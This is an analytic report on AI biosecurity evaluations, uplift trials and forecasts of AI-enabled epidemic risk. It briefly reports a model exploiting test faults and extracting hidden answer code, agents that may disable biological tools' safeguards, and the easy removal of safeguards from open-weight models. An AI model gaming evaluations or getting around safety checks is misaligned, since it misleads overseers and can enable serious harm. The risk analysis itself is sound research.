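GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four tests. Its largest gain was on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio put this gain at about nine points over GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, not the 53% in the table. Some of the gain in the table must therefore come from differences between versions or test settings. Even nine points is a large rise in under three months, and it came on the test closest to the expertise that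 CB-2 concerns.

Other results were less impressive. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex, another 2026 model, scored 43.8% on its written version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a standard protocol. That is just above the median scientist's 42% but below the 54% OpenAI used as its expert baseline. A model can evidently answer obscure virology questions better than any specialist and still be fairly ordinary at correcting protocols.

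SecureBio's staff also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. In one conversation, an expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. The model had reproduced what competent researchers decided to do next, which shows good planning more than originality, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that models are short of ideas. In the LabBench study of real research decisions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were much less reliable at choosing the next experiment. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use work (research that could serve good or harmful ends), although they still had to make up for its limited judgement.

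GPT-5.5 usually discussed sensitive topics in general terms and withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help novices got, but that the general discussion might still benefit experienced people, who need direction more than instructions. Safeguards designed around the novice threshold may therefore be least effective against the users most able to act on an answer. Some refusals also contained part of the answer.

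After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested it again with OpenAI's safeguards on. The model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, which SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and answered 99% of the harmless biology questions. The best systems refused over 90% of the high-risk questions.

### Agents that operate biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models built for a narrow scientific task, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new sequences. They can do things a chatbot can't, but using them has usually required skill in both biology and programming. An AI agent can now choose a tool, prepare the data, run the program and interpret the result.

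The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two dangers of combining AI agents with biological tools. Agents could let people use tools they don't understand, which would lower the barrier to entry without any scientific advance. They could also increase the maximum harm experts can cause, by helping them search many more designs or link several tools into one process.

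The paper reports no experiments of its own and mostly describes what may happen, but it cites two RAND studies from summer 2026. One found that agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The other suggested that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

SecureBio provides more direct evidence from a test in which an agent has to rebuild a published biological tool from the scientific paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Some developers try to prevent misuse by restricting who can use a tool or by leaving dangerous data out of its training. Restricting access achieves less if an agent can rebuild the tool. The result doesn't show that an agent could restore a capability that depended on unpublished data, although the Frontier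 Model Forum warns that further training may partly recover what developers filtered out.

GPT-5.6 Sol also got the best results so far on the parts of a protein-design process that it agreed to attempt. A version without refusals set a record on a test of getting around DNA suppliers' checks, but its method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task. Anthropic plans to drop its own version of this test because the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work and reject ones that might.

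Nearly all tests of design have that problem. Anthropic reported that the 30 proteins Mythos 5 delivered were complete and ranked, but did not report that any of them worked. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test models and tools together. This would show more of what an agent can produce on a computer, but someone would still have to make the designs to learn whether they do anything.

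### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on DNA had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some differed enough from any known virus to count as new, and a mixture of the working viruses could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

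This is stronger evidence on novelty than any of the developers' tests, because the viruses exist and work. It also shows that a specialised tool can produce something new even if a general chatbot produces few original ideas, so someone who combined the two might not need original ideas from the chatbot.

But the result is a long way from a novel human pathogen. The researchers started from one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, and could test hundreds of designs quickly because it grows in ordinary laboratory bacteria. About 95% of the designs failed. The models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. Experts did the work, from retraining the models to choosing which designs to make. The new genomes also did only what a familiar virus already did. Designing a virus with a new and dangerous property would be harder, because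 computers can't yet predict such properties reliably.

### Five cases of worrying use

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological use of its models. Such cases are evidence about whether people are trying to use models this way, while tests measure only what people could do if they tried.

Cases like these can show that a developer's concern about misuse is not purely hypothetical, but without a control group they can't establish uplift. Intent is also hard to establish from conversations, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

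The count of five also can't give a rate of attempted attacks, because it depends on how many conversations Anthropic examined, what it counted as worrying and how many users its monitoring missed. An expert who breaks a project into ordinary-looking questions would be among the hardest to notice, and people running open-weight models on their own computers would not appear at all.

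## From test results to a yearly probability of an epidemic

Turning a model's score on a virology test into a probability that someone will start an epidemic requires analysing the whole path to an attack, as Peppin and colleagues called for. Most people who could misuse a model will never want to, and most of those who try will probably fail at something the test didn't cover.

One way to connect a test result to a risk is to multiply a chain of estimates:

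yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ people with the means × share who could make the agent × share who would get past the practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release spreads

Multiplying the result by the deaths in a typical epidemic gives the expected deaths per year.

Uplift mainly affects two factors in this chain, the share of people who could make the agent and the share who could overcome the practical obstacles. Question benchmarks and laboratory trials are evidence about the first, and trials of written attack plans are evidence about the second. Doubling either share doubles the yearly chance of an epidemic if everything else stays the same, so even a large uplift adds only a tiny risk if almost nobody would try. But the other factors may change too. More people may try if it looks easy, and people who succeed only because of a model may be worse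 at avoiding detection.

Researchers have estimated the yearly chance both by asking forecasters for it directly and by estimating each factor in the chain.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology. The paper described the study as the largest of expert views on LLM-enabled biorisk.

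The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then asked for forecasts in 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular capability. The median rose to 1.5% if models tested in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. The institute described the generalist forecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

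Most participants expected models to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and most thought the VCT result would come after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, only months after the survey. Models had probably met a second condition as well, by doing well on long written questions about creating biological threats.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. This was slightly lower than the median forecast for a model matching virologists on a written test, which is hard to explain because the influenza scenario would be far more dangerous. The difference between the medians could be due to chance, but the experts evidently did not see a large difference in risk between the two scenarios.

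### Whether 1.5% is today's risk

Part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other advances in AI that forecasters would have expected to accompany the VCT result, rather than the direct effect of the result itself. For someone who expected the result after 2030, seeing it by early 2026 would have meant that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, probably in many other ways too. The fact that models have met the VCT condition therefore does not necessarily mean that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

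The two forecasts also imply that participants thought the condition was unlikely. Someone who believed both figures could give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Group medians don't have to fit together this way, but the 20% limit is consistent with most participants expecting the result much later.

Someone who held these views should have moved to 1.5% when o3 matched the top team, unless other new evidence changed their estimate. The Active Site trial provided such evidence, because participants who could use o3 and other strong models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than the control group.

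A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is a more direct test of the 1.5% figure. The institute asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, from a laboratory accident or an attack, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. It planned the survey after Active Site contacted it in August 2025, when o3's VCT score had been public for months. The median forecast was still 0.3%. Three months later, the institute told the forecasters the trial's result, and 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

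The second group contained different people, and some may not have known about the VCT result. Still, this is good evidence that informed forecasters did not believe the probability was 1.5% once models had met the condition.

Models matched virologists on VCT much sooner than forecasters expected, but helped novices in the laboratory much less than forecasters expected. Both forecasting errors make sense if forecasters thought that test scores and practical help would rise together more closely than they have. The 1.5% forecast relied on that link, so it was probably too high for the models of 2025.

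That doesn't establish that 0.2% is right for the models of 2026 or later. Forecasters expected models to reach their VCT results at least five years later than they did, and could also be underestimating how soon models will help with laboratory work. The second survey asked for their forecasts if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different result. The median rose to 0.7% if a quarter of the people with models completed the core tasks, and to 1.3% if half did. Trial results like these are a better guide than a VCT score because they measure work that people have carried out.

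### Righetti's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit GovAI, estimates each factor in the chain separately. Its estimates cover only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, compared with the surveys' threshold of 100,000 deaths.

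Righetti imagines AI systems that pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from start to finish within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans in two weeks, and a panel of judges rates the plans 7 out of 9 on average, using a scale like RAND's. If AI passed both tests and nobody added new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

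The table shows the main estimates. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies once AI has passed both tests. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Wet-lab biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
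| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 4.4% | 0.07% → 1.3% |

Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed calculation treats similar figures as success rates, and so does this table.

The last row adds up to a yearly chance of release of about 0.9% now and 6.9% with AI. Righetti estimates that one release in five would become an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.17% now and 1.4% with AI. The published figures of 0.15% and 1.0% are lower because they are the midpoints of simulations in which every estimate varies across a range.

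Biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk in the first case, though they are a tiny minority of the people in the table. With AI, science graduates account for more than 60% of the risk. They outnumber wet-lab biologists with doctorates by more than a hundred to one, so even a modest success rate among them produces much of the risk.

The ten-point gain among graduates would by itself raise the yearly chance from 0.17% to about 0.57%. Adding the higher success rates for the other two groups brings it to 0.81%. The rest of the increase, to 1.4%, comes from the assumption that AI would double the share of graduates and others who try. That assumption accounts for nearly half of the total rise, but no uplift trial measures the share who try.

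Righetti also assumes that only about half of would-be attackers keep going each time the effort required doubles, so about 8% of those who put in a month would continue for a year. The experts surveyed thought a science graduate would have less than a 1% chance of making the virus after three months of work, but about 7% after a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little to the overall risk. To add a lot, it would have to make success possible within three to six months, before most people stop.

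### Deaths per epidemic

In Righetti's model, AI that passes both tests adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, raising the total from 2,000 to 14,000. These figures are averages over many years. In most years nobody would die in such an attack, but in a rare year a very large number would.

The yearly chance rises by 0.85 percentage points, and dividing 12,000 by 0.0085 gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti put a higher estimate into the model, 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The two figures differ because the published results are midpoints of skewed simulation results, and multiplying midpoints doesn't generally give the midpoint of the product.

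The average number of yearly deaths with AI is higher than the midpoint estimate of 14,000, probably several times higher, because the very high outcomes pull it up. The 90% range runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally use the average.

Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers identify a virus likely to cause an epidemic, the estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave somewhat lower estimates. With AI help, their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This rough agreement is only modest support for the model, because the reviewers were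 responding to Righetti's analysis.

### Comparing the model with the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial is the closest published test of Righetti's laboratory condition, which requires a ten-point gain. The group with models completed the three core tasks 1.4 percentage points less often than the control group. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so even its upper end is below ten points.

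The tasks were also easier than making influenza from start to finish. But participants had eight weeks instead of three months, and more time might have helped the group with models more than the control group.

From the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42. Applying this multiplier to the graduates and the others in the epidemic model, and leaving the biologists unchanged, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to only 0.17%. The upper end of their interval, 2.62, raises it to about 0.22%. These figures assume that the same multiplier would apply to the whole process of making influenza, and that no more people would try.

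The increase is small because biologists with doctorates contribute most of the risk at the start. If AI doubled their success rate and helped no one else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.25%, more than the trial's highest plausible uplift for novices would produce. The risk model's current estimate therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps trained biologists, which no published wet-lab trial has measured.

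The evidence against the second condition is better for the models of 2023 than for current ones. The best plan in RAND's exercise scored 5.24 out of 9, well below Righetti's average of 7. The attack plans in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5 also had critical gaps, but that exercise had no internet-only group.

Newer models might come close to the laboratory condition just by giving better advice on molecular cloning. Such advice could have produced an 18% completion rate in the Active Site trial, about 12 points above the control group's, although the trial's tasks were easier. The forecasters in the second survey expected much slower progress. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The 2030 figure is only about 4 points above the original control group's rate.

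Righetti's 1.0% is therefore an estimate for AI systems that nobody has shown to exist, so it should not be quoted as the current risk. The trial result is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not create a risk that high by helping novices.

### How far these numbers can be trusted

The historical record is only weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that there is no suspected past case of a bioweapon killing more than 100,000 people. But 50 years would pass without such an event about 60% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 93% of the time if it were 0.15%. Fifty years without one is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower figure.

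Few people have tried to cause an epidemic. Righetti examined past attempts to obtain biological agents and judged that, over about 30 years, roughly two science graduates might have chosen a virus that could cause an epidemic if they had been able to make one. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested a rate ten times higher. The model's estimate for graduates lies between these two rates, and the top of its range is 100 times the bottom.

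The public record may also miss many attempts. The US has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was more than ten a year, over 30 times the publicly known rate. If the same were true of attempts to make a virus, Righetti's estimate would be too low. However, ricin is far easier to obtain, so the comparison may not be a good guide to viruses.

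Asking experts doesn't make up for this lack of data. In the survey Righetti used, they estimated the rate of attempts among biologists with doctorates at roughly 1 to 100 per million each year. At the top of that range, the model would predict about two successful releases of a home-made virus every year, which is clearly not happening. Righetti suspected that some people had misread the question and chose 0.3 per million instead. That was a sensible correction, but it means one of the model's most important estimates is largely one person's judgement.

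Those answers came from the same 68 people who gave the forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% in the first Forecasting Research Institute survey. The survey and the model are therefore not independent, so their rough agreement provides less support for either estimate than it seems to.

An earlier tournament had a similar problem. From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about many kinds of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces their median forecasts of the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The superforecasters gave 0.25% for 2030 and 1.5% for 2050, while the experts gave 1.22% and 8%.

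Yet when the tournament asked how many times bioweapons would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median answer was zero for both states and other attackers. That is hard to reconcile with an 8% chance of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million. Williams suggests people may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts of particular causes, or may have been thinking of causes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. Laboratory accidents could also explain some of the difference. The tournament also had only 14 biological risk experts, many of them graduate students, and not everyone answered every question.

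It is unclear whose forecasts deserve more weight. Before the Active Site results came out, the virologists in the later survey predicted that 30% of the control group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The 15 people who were most accurate about the trial also gave a lower median risk for 2028, which fell from 0.18% to 0.10% once they knew the result. But skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not carry over to predicting an event that has never happened.

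The forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians show. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their answers were much closer together in the second round, after they had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts. They probably converged partly because they had learned something, but people also tend to move towards the group when they have little evidence of their own. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that even well-informed people cannot agree on how worried to be because large AI-enabled attacks have never happened.

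In the preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers and considers how far the results of biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner worked for years at Signature Science, a company that tests AI models for developers, and is now at the University of Virginia. In Righetti's model, for example, a benchmark such as VCT gives only indirect evidence about one of the six factors, the share of people who could make the virus, and none about the other five. Righetti rates the available evidence as low for that factor, as well as for the share who would try and the chance that a release would spread.

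The strongest argument for doing the calculation anyway is that developers and governments must judge the risk either way. A company that releases a model has decided that the added risk is acceptable, even if it never writes down a number. When the estimates are explicit, other people can find the ones that matter most and challenge them. In Righetti's model, a wet-lab trial with trained biologists or better data on how many people attempt such attacks could change the result considerably. Righetti thinks governments may already hold some of that data in private.

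## Extending the capability trend to 2030

Whether AI systems as capable as those in Righetti's 1% estimate will exist by 2030 depends on how fast models improve. The obvious way to estimate that is to extend past test scores, and AISI's private biology questions have one of the longest records. The best models scored about 23% on them in 2022 and about 61% in 2025, a gain of nearly 13 percentage points a year. At that rate, a model would answer every question correctly around 2028.

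That is only the date when the test would stop being useful. Continuing the line to 2030 gives an impossible score of about 124%. One fix is to extend the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage, because odds have no upper limit. The odds rose about fivefold in three years, from 0.3 to 1.6, and growth at the same rate would bring the score to 89% in 2028 and 96% in 2030.

A score of 96% is at least possible, but nobody knows what a model with that score could help a person do. Models had passed the experts' average more than a year before the Active Site trial, yet novices with models did no better on the trial's main outcome than novices without them. AISI warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast, because its tests don't capture everything that determines a model's real-world impact.

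### Choosing a test and a starting date

Extending the trend on a harder test gives a later date. The table shows SecureBio's scores for OpenAI's models on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where expert virologists average about 22%.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
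| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

The last two scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A straight line from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 100% in mid-2030, about two years later than the line through AISI's scores. A line starting from GPT-5 instead reaches it in spring 2029. Scores rose eight or nine points in the four months from o1 to o3, again in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5, and again in the seven months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The uneven pace could be a slowdown followed by an acceleration, or noise around a steady trend.

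AISI's charts hide some of this unevenness because they plot the best score so far, so their lines can never fall. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio described these as mixed changes without a "distinct step change" in biological capabilities. The two lower scores would not appear on a chart of record scores. A record can also rise by luck when developers release more models, because each new model is another chance at an unusually high score.

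### What developers leave out of their reports

Even a long series of scores is useful only if the test stays the same. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of VCT in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o1 and o3 scored 59%, so anyone extending those figures would have concluded that progress in virology had stopped. When SecureBio tested the same two models in its recommended format, where they must find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have been close to its practical maximum, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

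STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, would make changes like this easier to notice. Developers following it would report how their version of a test differs from the original, which model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they drew out the model's abilities and how uncertain the scores are. They would also give predictions of near-term performance, which outsiders could later check. A developer that can't safely publish a detail can have an independent body confirm it instead.

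Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. None met the other seven. In particular, no report included an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model and what tools it had, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

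The best reporting on any single test was much less complete than the combined total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, and Anthropic met 11 of 23 for LAB-Bench. Google met at most 5 of 19 for any test and gave no human scores to compare with Gemini's. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on the other three. But the experts had taken VCT in a harder format than Gemini had, which made Gemini look better.

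All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, though the companies' safety teams could dispute the assessments. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders lacked information they needed to extend a trend, but it doesn't show that the tests were bad, because STREAM measures only the reporting. The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks, and by 2026 Anthropic's hardest decisions depended more on trials and red-teaming with people.

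The missing details about prompts and tools can affect scores as much as months of model progress. AISI raised one model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving its instructions and giving it more tools. A gain of that size on AISI's biology questions would equal about nine months of the trend. If testers improve their prompts and tools each year, the trend overstates how fast the models themselves are improving.

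Developers also withhold results that would help outsiders judge how fast models are improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much the company's models were speeding up its own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for them.

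### Dates of threshold decisions

Each developer risk rating is a judgment about all the evidence, which might seem to avoid the problem of changing tests. OpenAI rated o1-preview as Medium in September 2024 and treated ChatGPT agent as High ten months later, in July 2025. At that pace, the first Critical rating in biology would have come in May 2026.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in November 2026 OpenAI still rated its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, High in biology and chemistry, although it rated both Critical in cybersecurity.

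Two ratings are far too few to establish a pace, and OpenAI changed its definitions between them. The dates of ratings also depend on how cautious a company is and how it words its thresholds. Google and Anthropic have changed their wording too.

Ratings also don't show progress between two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports tests of High and Critical biological capabilities separately. Mowshowitz found slightly lower results than before on the High tests and a small net improvement on the Critical tests. The rating would have stayed at High whether the model had improved a little, improved a lot or got slightly worse.

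### Task length as a yardstick

METR's time horizon is a popular alternative because it has no maximum score. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

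Small differences in the doubling time produce very different task lengths by the end of 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months gives tasks that would take a person about 250 years of full-time work. The chart's earlier pace of about four months gives 100 years. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks was doubling at least every eight months up to mid-2025, and doubling every eight months gives less than a year and a half. The faster extrapolations quickly go beyond anything METR could test, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes 250 years.

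The horizon is already hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Models also do less well in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted.

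But OpenAI's figures don't suggest slow progress. Agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Naam's evidence is a good reason to start from a lower level than METR's, but a weaker reason to expect little growth.

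### From software to biology

AISI notes that task lengths have also been rising in mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming, but does not mention biology. In the fields it lists, a computer can usually check an answer within seconds, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding success. This training is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update supports this. Its staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

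Much of laboratory biology gives slow and unclear feedback. Cells take days to grow however fast the AI adviser is, and it is often unclear why a culture failed. An agent can try hundreds of solutions to a programming problem in a week and keep the one that works, but a week in a laboratory may produce a single result.

The scores since 2025 also suggest that the link between METR's time horizon and biology capability is loose. If the horizon doubled about every four months, it grew roughly 27-fold between the releases of o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the odds of a correct answer on VCT only doubled. A longer horizon therefore can't be converted into a biology score, let alone into success in a laboratory. Because the two scales differ, the comparison doesn't prove that biology is progressing more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra is more direct evidence of a loose link, because its biology results were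 mixed even though it was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

The horizon is probably a better guide to biological work done entirely on a computer. In SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological tools, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the originals' performance, depending on the tool. Rebuilding these tools is essentially software engineering with a scored result, and progress has been fastest on that kind of work.

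### A 2025 forecast, graded

In the second half of 2025, one forecaster published median dates for four levels of help with biological weapons. The forecaster equated help for novices with OpenAI's High threshold, and help for experts with OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's earlier CBRN-4. The forecast came out before the results of the Active Site trial, so we can now compare it with them.

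| Kind of help | Median forecast | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, known threats | Already reached | Expert opinion and better written plans, but no wet-lab trial | Plausible |
| Novices, known threats | Late 2025 | Developers applied safeguards, but the wet-lab trial found no significant gain overall | Not confirmed |
| Experts, novel threats | Late 2026 | Anthropic made a close decision against CB-2, and OpenAI did not declare Critical | Depends on the definition |
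| Novices, novel threats | Early 2028 | Models are weak at producing new ideas without expert guidance | Too early to grade |

The second forecast looks right if a developer's decision counts as reaching the threshold, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both using stronger safeguards by late 2025. But these decisions were precautions, and Google judged that its Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The Active Site trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, so the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

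The third forecast is a useful test of time horizons, because the forecaster used them to choose the date. The forecaster reasoned that a model could help experts with novel work once it could reliably complete tasks that take an expert about eight hours. The forecaster expected the 50% horizon to reach eight hours around April 2026 and the 80% horizon to follow in December, assuming that the 80% horizon is usually about a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's latest measure of the 50% horizon is 40 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of about ten hours, so by that measure models met the software condition on time.

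It's much less clear that they met the biological one. The forecast looks close to right under the CBRN-4 wording, which included substantially speeding up existing work, because Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably do this for an expert team. But Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the current CB-2 wording.

OpenAI's latest evidence is more relevant to the fourth forecast than the third. The company asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). An expert attacker would bring ideas and ask much more specific questions, so the result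 offers only limited reassurance about how much models could help experts. It suggests that in late 2026, models were still far from leading a novice to a new threat.

Four dates from one forecaster can't show whether this way of forecasting works. The dates were medians, so even an excellent forecaster would expect about half of them to be too early. The errors are still informative. The forecast of software progress was about right, but the biological dates are still in dispute a year later, mainly because people define the thresholds differently and nobody has run the trials that could settle the question.

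### When open-weight models catch up

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once they release it, so when an open-weight model first gains an ability may matter more for forecasting misuse than when the best closed model does. AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. The four-month figure comes from a general index of question-based tests, and the eight-month figure, an upper bound, comes from METR's longer tasks. AISI suggests that the figures differ because developers behind the leaders may be optimising for popular benchmarks, or because their models may do relatively worse on long tasks.

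Applying this lag to four closed models gives rough dates for when open-weight models would match them.

| Closed model | Release | Open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| o3, about twice the virologists' average on VCT | April 2025 | August to December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3 | May 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, judged close to CB-2 | June 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
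| GPT-6.2 Astra, about 61% on VCT | November 2026 | March to July 2027 |

The first two periods have passed, and RAND's recent tests fit the estimate. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, describes the biological capabilities of several open-weight models as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was still cheap and easy.

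These dates are less certain than the table makes them look. The lag was measured on general tests, and an open-weight model could match o3 at mathematics without matching it at virology. AISI found that the gap narrowed until January 2025, but after that the estimates depended on the test. The gap could widen again if training the best models becomes too expensive for the developers that release their parameters, or if those developers stop releasing them.

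The lag matters most for models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. If an open-weight model matches it by early 2027, that restriction will have delayed wider access to its capabilities by less than a year. By the same estimate, open-weight models would match the closed models of spring 2030 by the end of that year. Companies have somewhat more warning than the table suggests, because they test and use new models internally before releasing them.

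### Three trajectories to 2030

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI, security and technology, told Hindustan Times for *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance. The three trajectories below are for general-purpose models. Specialised biological design tools could progress differently, because a fairly small model can be powerful in one narrow area if it is trained on good genetic or structural data.

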